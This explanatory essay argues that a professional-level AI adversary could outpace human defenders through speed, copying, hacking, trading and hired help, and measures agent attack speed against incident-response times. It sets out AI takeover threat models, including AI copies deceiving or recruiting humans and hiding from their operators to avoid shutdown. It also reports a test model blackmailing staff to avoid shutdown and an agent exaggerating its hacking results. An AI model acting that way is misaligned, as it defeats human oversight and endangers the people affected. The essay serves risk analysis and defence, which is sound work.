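# Why a capable AI adversary might outpace human defenders: speed, copying, hacking, trading and hired help

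## The argument and where it comes from

Debates about catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence often concern how capable a system would have to be to overpower the people trying to stop it. Many early writers supposed a superintelligence, a system far beyond any human in nearly every field, and much of the disagreement since has been about whether anyone could build one. Another argument starts from a system with only about the skills of a competent professional. Because such a system would be software, it could run fast, and its owner could copy it. If it could also break into computers, earn money and pay people for help, it might win a contest against people who are individually just as clever.

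In this argument, an *AI adversary* is one or more AI systems acting against the people who try to stop them, whether for their own goals or on a human attacker's orders. The *defenders* are the people and organisations that must notice, understand and stop the adversary, including security teams, software makers, market regulators and police.

The AI systems discussed here are mostly language models, which read and write text in *tokens*, units of about three quarters of an English word. A trained model consists of numbers, its *weights*, and anyone who has the weights and enough *compute* (computing hardware and running time) can run it. Each running instance is a *copy*. Copies share the same weights but may have different tasks and memories. An *agent* is a model that runs in a loop with tools such as a web browser, so it can take many steps towards a goal without a person directing each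 one. In computer security, a *vulnerability* is a software flaw that weakens the software's security, an *exploit* is a working method of using that flaw, and a *zero-day* is a vulnerability that has no fix when someone first finds or uses it.

### The premises

The argument has five premises and a conclusion.

1. An AI system has roughly the skills of an able remote worker: it can do what a capable person can do through a computer.
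2. It works faster than people do.
3. Its operators, or the system itself, can copy it as often as the available compute allows.
4. It can turn skill, speed and numbers into access to other people's computers, into money and into human help.
5. Defenders notice, decide and respond at human speed.
6. Therefore the system can gain ground faster than defenders can take it back.

The conclusion depends on whether the intruder takes over machines faster than defenders recover them. If it takes over ten a day and defenders recover twelve, it loses, however quickly it thinks. Its speed and numbers, and the defenders' slowness, help it only if they raise the first rate or lower the second. The outcome also depends heavily on how much a single defensive action achieves, since one software update can close the same hole on every machine that installs it. Of the five premises, the one about human speed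 is probably the easiest to challenge, because defenders can run AI agents too, and it holds only for the parts of defence that still have to wait for a person.

The argument does not require superintelligence, and it does not require robots, since the adversary acts through networks and through people who work for it. It also leaves aside whether any AI system would want to act against people, which philosophers usually treat as a separate question. *Nick Bostrom's "Superintelligence"*, an argument map from the Karlsruhe Institute of Technology, has one premise that a self-improving superintelligence could bring any resources on earth under its control, and another that cognitive abilities do not determine a system's final goals. One can therefore accept the capability argument and still think an AI revolt unlikely. The danger would remain, because a human attacker can supply the motive.

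### From superpowers to numbers

The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the best-known early account of what an AI system would need to take control of the world in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*. He described six "cognitive superpowers", and *Superintelligence 8*, a reading-group summary of the chapter, lists them with their uses. Intelligence amplification would let the system improve its own mind, and strategizing would let it reach distant goals against opposition. Social manipulation would win it support and help it escape human control. With hacking it could steal hardware, money and infrastructure. Technology research would yield weapons and surveillance, and economic productivity would pay for the rest. Bostrom counts an ability as a superpower only if it substantially exceeds the combined capabilities of the rest of civilisation. In his scenario, the system reaches that level by improving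 itself, then prepares in secret while pretending to be friendly before acting openly.

The summary also quotes an objection from the computer scientist Ernest Davis, who doubted that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. He pointed out that brains grew a great deal before humans appeared, without a comparable gain in power. He suggested that a supercomputer might be to a person as an elephant is to a mouse. His objection has less force against an argument based on speed and copying, which does not depend on superior intelligence. It still bears on the fourth premise, because someone has to show that skill converts into power for each route to access, money or help.

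Bostrom's book contains a second list that is more relevant here, reprinted in AI Impacts' *Sources of advantage for digital agents over biological agents*. It gives ten advantages, five of hardware and five of software, that a digital mind might have over a biological one. Neurons fire at most about 200 times a second, while a modern processor runs at about two billion cycles a second. Owners of a program can make as many exact copies as their hardware will hold. A "copy clan", Bostrom's phrase for a group of nearly identical programs with a common goal, would avoid the quarrels and conflicting goals of human organisations. A billion copies could synchronise their databases periodically, so that each had whatever any of them had learned in the previous hour. Bostrom added that this memory transfer needs standardised formats and would not work between any two machine minds chosen at random.

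Kaj Sotala, then at the University of Helsinki, had already made much of this argument in his 2012 paper *Advantages of Artificial Intelligences, Uploads, and Digital Minds*. He compared minds by their "optimization power", an agent's general ability to achieve its goals. Allies and resources add to that ability as much as intelligence does, so a mind of ordinary intelligence could have a lot of it. He grouped the possible advantages under hardware, self-improvement, co-operation, and the handicaps of human reasoning. The philosopher John Danaher later named the general claim the "Decisive Advantage Thesis" in a post for the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies.

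Sotala's treatment of speed shows how a modest edge accumulates. A mind that thinks 10% faster than its rival gains more than an extra month in every year, and he expected it to outcompete any rival with equal skills and resources. Extra hardware does not always buy such an edge, however. He cited Amdahl's law, a standard result in computing: if a fraction *f* of a task can run in parallel, then *n* processors speed up the whole by a factor of

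1 / ((1 − *f*) + *f*/*n*).

When *f* is 0.9, a thousand processors finish the job only about ten times faster, because the tenth that must run in sequence takes as long as before. A thousand copies of an AI would face the same limit if they shared one job, but not if each had a separate job.

Sotala also gave figures for copying. Hardware limits how many copies of itself a digital mind can run, but it could buy or steal more. For theft, he looked at botnets, networks of computers that criminals have hijacked, which reached 350,000 machines on the highest estimate he cited. Home computers in a volunteer science project at the time averaged roughly 3.4 billion operations a second each. If future machines were a hundred times as powerful and a mind needed 10<sup>13</sup> operations a second, a botnet of that size could run about 12,000 copies. This result depends mostly on the guess about how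 much compute a mind needs. Sotala also cited an estimate that an exact emulation of a human brain would need at least 10<sup>18</sup> operations a second, in which case the same botnet could not run even one copy.

Sotala discussed the objection that corporations, governments and universities are already intelligent agents more powerful than any individual, so AI would merely give organisations more of what they have. He replied that an organisation can do more things at once by adding people, but cannot make anyone think faster. Organisations also lose efficiency as they grow, and smaller interest groups within them divert them from their original goals. Copies of one mind might avoid that problem if their makers built them without self-interest. This part of his case is weaker, as he admitted, because perfect co-operation depends on digital minds being easy to understand and modify. He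 also left open how far anyone could realise the advantages he listed.

Holden Karnofsky, who co-founded the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, put the argument in close to its present form in the 2022 Cold Takes essay *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*. He recapped Bostrom's superpowers, then set them aside and assumed an AI system that can do anything a person working remotely from a computer can do, but no more. He also assumed that developing such a system costs far more than running it, so the computers used for training could afterwards run several hundred million copies, by his estimate. In his scenario, the copies earn money to pay for hardware that runs more copies, and some of them work on using the hardware more efficiently. Before long, the copies are comparable to humanity in both number and resources. Karnofsky likened them to a huge and growing population of highly skilled people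 on another planet trying to bring down civilisation using only the internet.

Karnofsky accepted that the AI systems would have a harder time if people could switch off their servers, and much of his appendix concerns how they might get around this. They could recruit human allies, through deception, threats or honest promises, and have them rent servers and property that would appear to be under ordinary human control. They could also find security holes in the computers of the company that runs them and use these to make it look as if they were working honestly. Once they had a safe base, they could make money through quantitative trading and break into more systems. The fourth premise, which covers access, money and human help, comes almost directly from this appendix.

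Karnofsky called the appendix speculative, and the essay depends on a large assumption. He asked readers to suppose that AI systems across the world "coordinate with each other" to overthrow humanity, and he set aside why they would. His reply to the hope that rival AI systems would keep one another in check depends on the same assumption. Without coordination, several hundred million copies would be more like a workforce than a single adversary.

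### Millions of instances at 10 to 100 times human speed

Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, put figures on both speed and numbers in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), which repeats a definition of "powerful AI" from his earlier essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. Under that definition, the hardware that trains a model could later run millions of instances of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. An instance could work alone for hours, days or weeks, and the instances could take on unrelated tasks or collaborate as people do. They would have no bodies but could control existing machines through a computer. Amodei doubted that bodies were necessary for effective control, given how much people already do on behalf of others they have never met. He asked readers to imagine 50 million such minds appearing as a new country,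 able to take ten cognitive actions for every one that anybody else takes.

Amodei moves back towards Bostrom in one respect, since his system is smarter than a Nobel Prize winner across most relevant fields, whereas Karnofsky's is an able professional. His figure of 10 to 100 times human speed is part of a definition, not a measurement, but it is far lower than some earlier figures. Hendrycks (2023) argued in *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* that AI systems could, other things being equal, think a million times faster than people, because microprocessors run a million to a billion times faster than neurons. At that speed, a machine would do the equivalent of 11 days of human thinking in one second, compared with 10 to 100 seconds of it on Amodei's figures. Clock speed is a poor guide to the pace of thought, because a language model carries out a vast number of arithmetical operations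 for every token it writes. Amodei also noted that the model may have to wait for the physical world, or for the software it is using, to respond, a delay that the comparison with neurons leaves out.

*From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Google DeepMind researchers, gives a more recent list of advantages. The paper is mainly about how AI might progress from human-level ability to superintelligence, defined as outperforming large groups of human experts on virtually all tasks. But the six advantages in its table apply to digital systems in general, not only superintelligent ones, and they grow with more or faster compute. Most have a counterpart in Bostrom's 2014 list.

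| Advantage in Genewein and colleagues | What it consists of | Nearest item in Bostrom's list |
|---|---|---|
| Input and output speed | Current language models take in several books within seconds | Greater data flow through added sensors |
| Internal processing speed | More compute speeds up one line of reasoning or runs many side by side | Speed of computational elements |
| Working memory and memorisation | Working memory can far exceed a person's; today's systems already memorise large parts of the internet | Storage capacity |
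| Substrate independence | A system can move from one computer to another, perhaps while it runs | None |
| Lossless replication | An exact copy includes the memories as well as the program; operators can back up, halt and resume it | Duplicability |
| High-bandwidth sharing of experience | Instances exchange recordings of what they did or, if they are alike, the raw learning signal | Memory sharing |

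The table omits goal coordination, the advantage of Bostrom's copy clan. Genewein and colleagues discussed it elsewhere as one possibility among several. Large collectives of similar AI systems might co-operate to an extreme degree, or very different specialists might compete as firms do in a market. The researchers thought it unclear which would happen. They also noted that a system may not learn to make good decisions merely from records of what another system did, and that digital hardware may use more energy than analogue computation would in principle. They did not think even a superintelligence would be omniscient or omnipotent.

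### Software's advantages and the criminal's

An AI adversary has speed, exact copying and shared memory because it is software. No human gang has these advantages, so researchers have to measure AI systems at work to find out how much they matter. Human criminals have used zero-day exploits, traded on stolen information and hired helpers, so court records and security reports can show how far each method took them and how they were caught. Those cases cannot establish whether an AI adversary could do the same things more cheaply or in far greater numbers. It would meet many of the same obstacles, because a regulator can investigate a suspicious profit whoever placed the trade, and a hired helper can go to the police.

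Amodei separates the danger that AI systems act on goals of their own from the danger that people misuse obedient ones. In the second case, his imagined country becomes "a country of mercenaries". He argues that people with the skill to do the greatest harm seldom want to, because they tend to have careers and stable lives to lose. Misuse could spread because an AI system would give the same skill to people who have neither a career nor a stable life. Biology worries him most, but he extends the argument to any field where great destruction now takes skill and discipline.

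Much of the evidence about hacking concerns people who use AI. Criminals use general-purpose AI in cyberattacks, and underground marketplaces sell ready-made AI tools that lower the skill an attacker needs, according to AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, the press release for a scientific assessment chaired by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. These cases are good evidence of what the software can do but weaker evidence of what an AI system could do on its own, because the criminal typically chooses the victim, pays for the compute and owns the account that receives the money.

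Experiments on what AI systems do unprompted have the opposite weakness. Amodei describes a laboratory test in which researchers told Anthropic's model Claude that they were about to shut it down, and it sometimes blackmailed the fictional employees who controlled the shutdown. He takes such results as a sign that training can go wrong unpredictably, but he rejects the view that an AI revolt is inevitable or even probable from first principles. The test bears on whether a model might turn on its operators, but it gives little indication of whether the model could then keep itself running, find money and stay hidden from real defenders searching for it.

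## How fast AI agents read, write code and act

A language model reads text much faster than it writes it, and an agent also spends time running programs and waiting for other machines to respond. An AI system's speed advantage over a person is therefore largest for reading and smaller, often much smaller, for work that has to be complete and correct.

### Reading and writing

A language model can process all the tokens of its input in the same pass through its weights, because the text already exists. Each token it writes depends on the ones before it, so it has to generate them one at a time. A model can therefore read a 1,000-token letter in roughly one pass but needs a thousand passes to write a reply of the same length.

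In each of those passes the chips have to fetch the weights from memory again, which usually takes longer than the arithmetic. Suppose the weights fill 100 gigabytes and the memory delivers 3,000 gigabytes a second. The model can make at most 30 passes a second, which gives 30 tokens, or about 22 words. Operators usually make one pass serve many users, which raises total output but does not give anyone a quicker answer. To speed up each answer, they can spread the weights over several chips that fetch their shares simultaneously. They can also have a small model guess the next few tokens, which the large model checks together in a single pass, as it does when reading.

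In early 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek reported that an eight-chip server in its own service read about 73,700 tokens a second or wrote about 14,800, on average. More than half of the input was repeated text whose results the system had stored, so a server probably read new text at nearer 32,000 tokens a second. Many users shared the output, so each received only 20 to 22 tokens a second.

People silently read English non-fiction at an average of about 238 words a minute, according to Marc Brysbaert's 2019 review of reading studies. If an intruder stole 100,000 emails of 200 words each, one person would need about 1,400 hours, or 35 working weeks, to read them. The emails come to about 27 million tokens. A model processing 5,000 tokens a second would read them in an hour and a half, and a hundred such streams in parallel would take less than a minute. At DeepSeek's rate for fresh text,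 one server would take about 14 minutes.

These figures leave out anything the model writes about the emails. A 50-token note on each would come to five million tokens, which would take a single stream about 28 hours at 50 tokens a second. Notes on one email in a hundred would take only 17 minutes. Fast reading therefore helps an intruder who wants a few passwords or one compromising letter much more than one who wants a full catalogue. The intruder may also have to split the emails into batches, and the model could then miss connections between batches. If it wrongly flagged one email in a hundred, the intruder would have a thousand false leads to check.

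### A forecast from 2023

In 2023 the statistician Jacob Steinhardt estimated how fast language models would work by 2030. He took 380 words a minute as the speed of human thought. In April 2023 GPT-3.5 wrote about 1,200 words a minute and the more capable GPT-4 wrote 370, though GPT-4's speed rose to about 540 soon afterwards. Steinhardt's median forecast for 2030 was five times human speed, because he expected further increases to bring less practical benefit at around that point. His range ran from half to 20 times human speed.

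He also thought an operator could make a model faster by running fewer copies. He calculated that hardware running *k*³ copies of a model could instead run one copy *k*² times as fast. That copy would do only 1/*k* of the total work of the *k*³ copies, so each token would cost *k* times as much. With *k* = 5, an operator would replace 125 copies with one that runs 25 times as fast. A model that began at five times human speed would then run at 125 times human speed and could do a day's thinking in under 12 minutes, at five times the price per token.

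Steinhardt's median corresponds to about 42 tokens a second, and his higher figure to about 1,060. DeepSeek's users were getting about 21 tokens a second in early 2025. In February 2026 OpenAI said that GPT-5.3-Codex-Spark, a small coding model on specialised chips, wrote more than 1,000 tokens a second. A model has therefore reached roughly the higher speed well before 2030, though it is less capable than OpenAI's best.

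The extra cost of speed may also matter less over time. Genewein and colleagues cite one estimate that the price of reaching a given benchmark score has fallen five- to tenfold a year since 2023, and another that puts the average fall at thirteenfold. At either rate, a fivefold premium would disappear in about a year for anyone content with the previous year's level of ability. An adversary may want more than that, however. Genewein and colleagues note that contests such as cyber-defence could require larger models, and that falling costs encourage both attackers and defenders to use much more AI.

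Steinhardt expected a model of 2030 to fail at some tasks that people find easy and to need human direction every several hours. He therefore warned against picturing it as a sped-up human and thought "sped-up worker" a better description.

### Speed on finished work

Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, objected to comparisons based on the clock speed of chips, such as the one Hendrycks made. He thought tokens per second was also a poor measure, because models trade speed for quality. A system can produce random tokens very quickly, but good ones take longer. GPT-4 wrote more slowly than GPT-3.5, yet Erdil thought it fair to call GPT-4 the faster thinker on any reasonably hard task. Otherwise, he argued, we would have to say that a calculator thinks faster than GPT-4.

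The objection has become more relevant as models have started writing out long reasoning before they answer. A model that writes 50 tokens a second and needs 30,000 tokens of reasoning to solve a problem takes ten minutes. A person who solves it in five minutes is faster, despite writing far less.

One reply to Erdil is that speeds can still be compared on tasks that both a person and a model can complete, where the models of the time were perhaps ten to a hundred times faster. This is reasonable, but anyone who makes this reply accepts his main point by comparing completed tasks. The answer could also vary with difficulty, since a system that has to search through many possibilities might be slower than an expert on the hardest problems and much faster on easy ones.

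Measures of an agent's speed also have to include failed attempts. If an attempt takes time *t* and succeeds with probability *p*, the average time to a success is *t*/*p*, provided the agent can recognise a failure and start again. An agent that needs ten minutes per attempt and succeeds once in five tries takes 50 minutes on average. If it cannot tell success from failure, somebody else has to check, and the total has to include the time that takes.

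### Half a million lines of code in eleven days

In 2026, Jarred Sumner, the creator of Bun, a program for running JavaScript software, used AI to translate its 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig into Rust in 11 days. A programmer translating 500 lines every working day would need more than four years. Genewein and colleagues list the translation among the feats they expect falling costs to put within almost anyone's reach.

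The agents nevertheless worked far more slowly than models can write. At ten tokens a line, a program of that length is about 5.4 million tokens, which one copy of a model writing 50 tokens a second could produce in 30 hours. The agents took eleven days, nearly nine times as long, and the gap is wider if several worked at once. They probably spent most of that time reading the old code, reasoning about it, running the new version and correcting errors.

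Translating code is also a favourable case, because the old program shows what the new one should do. An agent can run both and compare the results without waiting for a customer to report errors. Work on software vulnerabilities is often similarly easy to check, since an exploit either works or does not. In the 2025 final of a contest run by DARPA, the US military's research agency, seven teams' systems found a total of 54 vulnerabilities in four hours of computing time, according to Schneier on Security's *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity*. The essay, by Bruce Schneier, Heather Adkins and Gadi Evron, also says that the company XBOW topped a US leaderboard for reporting flaws after submitting more than 1,000 in a few months. The recipient still has to confirm each report and arrange a fix.

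### Attacks on computer networks

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests AI models, has built a simulated attack on a company network. It has 32 steps, from scouting the network to taking it over completely, and the institute estimates that a person would need about 20 hours to finish it. In April 2026 the institute reported that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview had completed the attack in three of ten attempts and averaged 22 steps per attempt. The simulation had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms. The 20-hour estimate doesn't measure how long the model took.

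In a chain of that length, reliability can matter more than speed. If each step succeeded 95% of the time, independently of the others, an agent would complete all 32 in about 19% of attempts and need five attempts on average. At 99% a step, it would succeed in about 72% of attempts and usually need only one or two. That improvement would save more time than doubling the model's writing speed. Real agents can often retry a failed step without starting again, so the difference would be smaller in practice.

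In 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a state-linked group, which it labelled GTG-1002, had used Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, for espionage. This Week Health's *State-Linked Hackers Use Claude Code to Conduct Espionage Campaign* (2025) reports that the group targeted about 30 prominent organisations. Anthropic estimated that groups of Claude Code instances did 80 to 90% of the tactical work. Human attackers previously had to start and check each phase by hand, according to CrowdStrike's *To Stop AI-Powered Adversaries, Defenders Must Fight Fire with Fire*.

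People still chose the targets and approved the most important steps, and only a few of the intrusions succeeded. Anthropic also found that Claude exaggerated its results and sometimes reported obtaining passwords that did not work. The operators had to check its claims, which used up some of the time the agents had saved.

In *AI agents are making breakout time obsolete* (Columbus, 2026), Adam Meyers, head of counter-adversary operations at the security company CrowdStrike, says that human attackers issue dozens of commands an hour and AI agents about 1,500, or one every 2.4 seconds. If "dozens" means between 36 and 60, the agents are roughly 25 to 40 times faster. He had also told SiliconANGLE about an intrusion in which an agent working for a group CrowdStrike calls Vault Panda issued 1,100 commands in 58 minutes. The two rates are similar, but both come from Meyers, so the second is not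 an independent check on the first.

More commands do not mean proportionately more progress, because an agent can try things that an experienced intruder would skip. Meyers did say that the commands were of fairly high quality, but he also said that the agents used known methods, only faster and in greater volume. Schneier on Security argues that AI agents need to excel in only one of speed, scale, scope and sophistication to be useful to an attacker, in which case the added speed and volume would be enough.

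In October 2026 CrowdStrike described four campaigns, traced between May and August, in which attackers used Claude Code. In the first, an attacker compromised at least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations. CrowdStrike found that when one organisation's defences blocked the agent's first attempt to reach the server that manages the network's accounts, the agent switched to another method 29 seconds later. Columbus reported that 17 minutes after that, the agent had taken five scrambled passwords from the server. A person would have had to read the error, think of an alternative and type it in. A block like this delays such an agent by half a minute unless it also alerts someone who can remove the intruder.

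The campaigns differed in how much the attackers left to the agents. The details below come from two accounts of CrowdStrike's findings, kv.by's *ИИ поставил кибератаки на конвейер* in Russian and Mynavi News' *AIエージェントを攻撃に使う4つの脅威アクターの実態とは。クラウドストライクが解明* (2026) in Japanese.

| Attacker | How the work was divided | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Spanish and English speaker | One agent chose the next step from a plan the attacker had set, and a second carried it out | At least 15 Argentine healthcare organisations compromised; medical records stolen from at least one |
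| Probably a Chinese speaker | One system could act almost alone; another shared tasks among specialised agents | More than 20 targets; intrusions into government bodies in two countries |
| Attacker in Indonesia with little training | Claude Code followed 819 ready-made sets of instructions, mostly public, and the attacker sometimes had to push it to continue | Several government domains and some private companies compromised |
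| Russian-speaking group | A single command started a seven-stage process, with wide freedom for the agent in how to break in | Corporate customers' data stolen from a US software supplier |

CrowdStrike also found that agents often reach their goal within an hour, according to Mynavi News. In one case, according to a CrowdStrike press release (2026), an agent used a single vulnerability to gain full control of a group of servers and copied 726 databases with nobody at the keyboard. The release advertises a product that imitates such attacks, so the company has an interest in making them sound formidable.

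The four campaigns are not a random sample either. CrowdStrike could study them because the attackers left their tools in folders that anyone could open. More careful attackers may use agents differently. Some may work more slowly, since a burst of 1,500 commands an hour can look suspicious.

Palo Alto Networks' security unit, Unit 42, has offered one of the few direct comparisons with human attackers. Sam Rubin, a senior vice president there, described an investigation in which an attacker's agents exploited 50 vulnerabilities and attack paths in ten hours. He said people would have needed "a couple of weeks", according to IT Brew's *CrowdStrike CEO*. The agents were eight times faster if he meant two 40-hour weeks, or about 34 times faster if he meant 14 days around the clock. Some of the difference comes from working without breaks, because an agent that runs all 168 hours of a week does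 about four times as much as a person working 40 hours at the same pace. The comparison rests on one case and a vendor's estimate of the human time. Both ratios are far below the gap in reading speed.

### The part that has to wait

Amdahl's law, which Sotala used to show the limits of extra processors, also applies to a faster model. The overall gain depends on how much of the job the model speeds up and by how much. If half the job is spent waiting for people or outside systems, making the other half a hundred times faster only about doubles the overall speed. If a tenth is spent waiting, the same speed-up makes the whole job about nine times faster.

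| Share of the job that waits | Rest 10 times faster | Rest 100 times faster | Rest instantaneous |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 1.8 times | 2.0 times | 2 times |
| 10% | 5.3 times | 9.2 times | 10 times |
| 1% | 9.2 times | 50 times | 100 times |

If waiting takes up only 1% of a job's time, a model ten times faster makes the whole job about nine times faster. If waiting takes up half the time, an attacker gains far more from removing a delay than from buying a faster model. Anthropic reported that AI did 80 to 90% of the tactical work for GTG-1002, which suggests a rough ceiling on the speedup. If the remaining 10 to 20% took a corresponding share of the time and the people doing it could not work faster, the whole operation could become at most five to ten times faster. The actual figure could be quite different, because Anthropic estimated the share of work, not of hours.

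An attack that Amazon recorded suggests that an AI agent can spend most of its time waiting. In July 2026, a decoy computer that Amazon's cloud division runs to attract intruders caught an agent completing a full attack in 12 minutes and 42 seconds. According to Columbus, CJ Moses, Amazon's chief information security officer, said the decoy logged 94 events without a single syntax error and the agent could respond in under half a second. If it always responded that quickly, its responses took at most 47 seconds in total, or 6% of the attack, so even an infinitely fast model would have saved less than a minute. Moses may have been describing only the quickest responses, in which case the model accounted for a larger share of the time.

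Programming teams run into the same limit when people review what agents write. Suppose a change takes a programmer six hours to write and a colleague two hours to review. If an agent writes it a hundred times faster, the change is ready in just over a quarter of the time. But if agents produce 40 changes a day and the reviewers can check only four, the backlog grows by 36 changes a day. Amdahl's law leaves this out because it treats the waiting time as fixed. To keep up, the team must find more reviewers, automate some of the checking or accept changes that nobody has read.

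Attackers can often skip much of the checking that slows legitimate work, as long as their mistakes do not give them away. A software company that releases a faulty change may harm its own customers, whereas an intruder whose command fails may lose only a few seconds. Attackers have less control over other delays, such as a victim's slow server, a bank that takes a day to release a payment or a hired helper who is asleep. But an agent can work on a second target while it waits, so these delays lengthen individual attacks without necessarily reducing the number under way.

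## How long human defenders take to respond

Delay hurts defenders more than it hurts an attacker's agents, because the intruder is already inside the defenders' network and may be copying files or moving to other machines.

### From alert to repair

Defenders have to notice an intrusion, investigate how far it has gone and decide what to do. They then contain the intruder by cutting off machines and accounts, repair the damage and fix the flaw that let the intruder in. Software helps at every stage, but part of each stage usually has to wait for a person.

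| Stage | What software often does | What usually waits for a person |
|---|---|---|
| Notice | Compares activity with known attack patterns and raises alerts | Reading the alert and taking it seriously |
| Investigate | Collects records and links related events | Judging whether odd activity is legitimate and what the intruder has reached |
| Decide | Suggests a response | Accepting the cost of shutting something down |
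| Contain | Isolates a machine or locks an account, within limits set in advance | Any step that would halt the organisation's work |
| Repair | Distributes updates and restores backups | Writing and testing a fix, arranging downtime, informing victims and regulators |

Defenders' speed in noticing an intruder is usually measured by dwell time, the period between the intruder's first activity and its detection. The security company Mandiant put the median at 416 days about 15 years ago and 11 days in 2024, according to TechTarget's *News brief*. Part of the fall comes from better monitoring and part from ransomware, whose operators reveal themselves when they demand money to unlock a victim's files. The figures therefore overstate how much defenders have improved.

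Investigation is slow largely because most alerts are false. If a company gets 1,000 alerts a day and an analyst needs ten minutes to check each one, it would need about 21 analysts working eight-hour shifts, perhaps to find a single real intrusion. With fewer analysts, some alerts wait or go unread. In a scenario that the training organisation SANS wrote for security teams, alerts go unanswered because they arrive over a weekend, marked with the wrong severity, and nobody on call gets a message.

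Defenders who contain a suspected intruder are partly betting that the alert is genuine. Suppose isolating a server costs *C* whether or not the alert is genuine, and averts a loss of *L* if it is. If the alert is genuine with probability *p*, isolating the server makes sense when *p* × *L* > *C*. A hospital that would lose €100,000 by shutting down its booking system, and could avert €2 million of damage, should shut it down if the alert is more than 5% likely to be genuine. Software can estimate *p*, but someone at the hospital has to judge the two costs and answer for the cancelled appointments if the alert is false.

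The person with the authority to isolate systems may be hard to reach. In Infosecurity Magazine's *Two Zero-Days Exploited in Attack on Dutch Institute for Vulnerability*, Tim Burke, who runs an IT services company, advised organisations to settle in advance who has that authority. Companies may also need outside investigators, insurers and lawyers, and Legal 500's *FBI Warns Of AI-Driven Cyberattacks Operating At “Machine Speed”* (2026) warns that specialist responders can be scarce when attacks surge. Jones (2026), in *Agentic attacks, critical flaws fuel demand for incident response*, reports a similar warning from Palo Alto Networks, which sells incident response and so gains from that demand. Its researchers think security teams will have to restructure to handle the workload.

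### The intrusion at the Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure

The Dutch Institute for Vulnerability Disclosure (DIVD) is a non-profit, staffed mostly by volunteers, that looks for software flaws and warns the people who can fix them. On 21 September 2026, an AI agent broke into the institute's network through two zero-days in Zammad, a program for handling support requests. Help Net Security's *AI agent used Zammad zero-days to breach Dutch vulnerability disclosure non-profit* (2026) quotes the institute as saying that the attackers went from a limited account to full control of the server "in seconds". They then reached other services and copied data.

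The incident reportedly took 19 minutes to detect, another 19 hours to get a first response and nine more hours to contain, a little over 28 hours in all. If these figures are right, detection took about 1% of the time and the wait for a response took two-thirds. Responding within an hour of the alarm would have saved 18 hours, compared with 19 minutes for detecting the incident instantly.

The published dates conflict. Infosecurity Magazine says that DIVD noticed suspicious activity on 24 September, which would rule out detection in 19 minutes. However, DIVD CSIRT, the institute's incident-response team, lists the case as starting on 22 September, the day after the break-in. A first response some 19 hours after the alarm could easily have fallen on that day. The team published its first post about the attack on the 24th, so the magazine may have taken the date from there.

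DIVD had advantages that many victims lack. Its staff investigate vulnerabilities for a living or as a hobby, and they had segmented the network, which kept the intruder from going deeper. The agent was also "loud and very very messy", in DIVD's words. Its password guessing disrupted another attack it was running at the same time, and it left comments explaining its actions, which helped the investigators reconstruct them. A quieter intruder might have gone unnoticed for much longer.

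After containing the breach, DIVD reported it to the data protection authority and the national cyber security centre, discussed its options with the police, and kept treating its systems as compromised until it could show otherwise. The stolen data included its volunteers' email addresses. DIVD also had to tell Zammad's maker about the flaws and warn other users. On 1 October, ten days after the break-in, neither flaw had a fix, and DIVD was telling users to move to a version that resisted the initial break-in or take the program offline.

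### The race to the second machine

*Breakout time* is how long an intruder takes to move to a second machine after entering a network. It matters because defenders can contain an intruder much more easily while the intruder controls only one machine. The average for cybercriminals was 98 minutes in 2021, according to CrowdStrike, and 29 minutes in 2025, according to TechTarget. CrowdStrike's averages come from intrusions it sees among its customers, and they exclude intruders whom defenders stop on the first machine.

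Another security company, ReliaQuest, found an average breakout time of 34 minutes among its own customers in 2025. It also reported that defenders took an average of 16 hours to contain an intruder by hand and four minutes with AI agents, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Accelerates Attacker Breakout Time to Just Four Minutes* (2026). The four minutes in that title refers to the fastest breakout ReliaQuest recorded. ReliaQuest sells the automated alternative, so it has a reason to make manual response look slow. But 16 hours isn't out of line with the Dutch case, or with an intrusion at the European Commission in January 2026 that took about nine hours to contain, according to Bright Defense's *Ivanti Data Breach*.

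A team that needs 16 hours to respond is too slow whether an intruder breaks out in 98 minutes, the average in 2021, or 29 minutes, the average in 2025. The faster average matters to better-prepared teams, because one that can contain an intruder in an hour would have beaten the average intruder in 2021 but not in 2025.

An average breakout time can also overstate how long a team usually has to respond. If nine intruders break out in ten minutes and the tenth takes 200, the average is 29 minutes, but a team that responds in 20 minutes would be too late for nine of the ten.

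Some intruders don't need to reach a second machine. On 5 November 2026 Microsoft described an agent that searched public code for exposed passwords and keys, and within five minutes was extracting secrets from a cloud service. Eurasia Review's *When Five Minutes Is Too Late* notes that a security team could meet a five-minute target for acknowledging the alert and still lose the data, but describes this as one case, not a typical time. According to Legal 500, attackers in some of the incidents behind an FBI alert that month took less than three hours to go from choosing a target to gaining privileged access.

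### From disclosure to exploitation

Defenders also have to race attackers when a software maker announces a flaw. A fix usually comes with the announcement, but attackers can learn from the announcement where to look, and they can compare the old and new versions of the program to see what changed. Mandiant found that the average time between the release of a fix and the first known exploitation fell from 63 days in 2018–19 to five days in 2023.

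Check Point, a security company, says AI can turn a newly disclosed flaw into a working exploit within hours. Gadget's *AI hacking has crossed over* (2026) reports the company's claim that some authorities have responded by requiring fixes within as little as 12 hours for the most critical systems exposed to the internet. *Advanced AI models increase cyber risks for institutions* (2026), from the Dutch financial regulator AFM, also warns that the time between disclosure and a working exploit is shrinking. Attackers may not use an exploit against every organisation with the flaw, but an organisation cannot know how long it will be spared.

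A zero-day is a flaw that attackers can exploit before defenders have a fix to install. Broadcom released a fix for a critical flaw in VMware vCenter, a program that manages virtual servers, on 19 November 2026. Attackers had been exploiting it since early September, according to the Dutch security company Tesorion, so even a customer who installed the fix within the hour could have been about 11 weeks too late. The attackers had used the flaw to copy a database from the system. An update fixes the flaw, but it doesn't recover the data or cancel passwords that the intruder already has.

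### Why repair takes weeks

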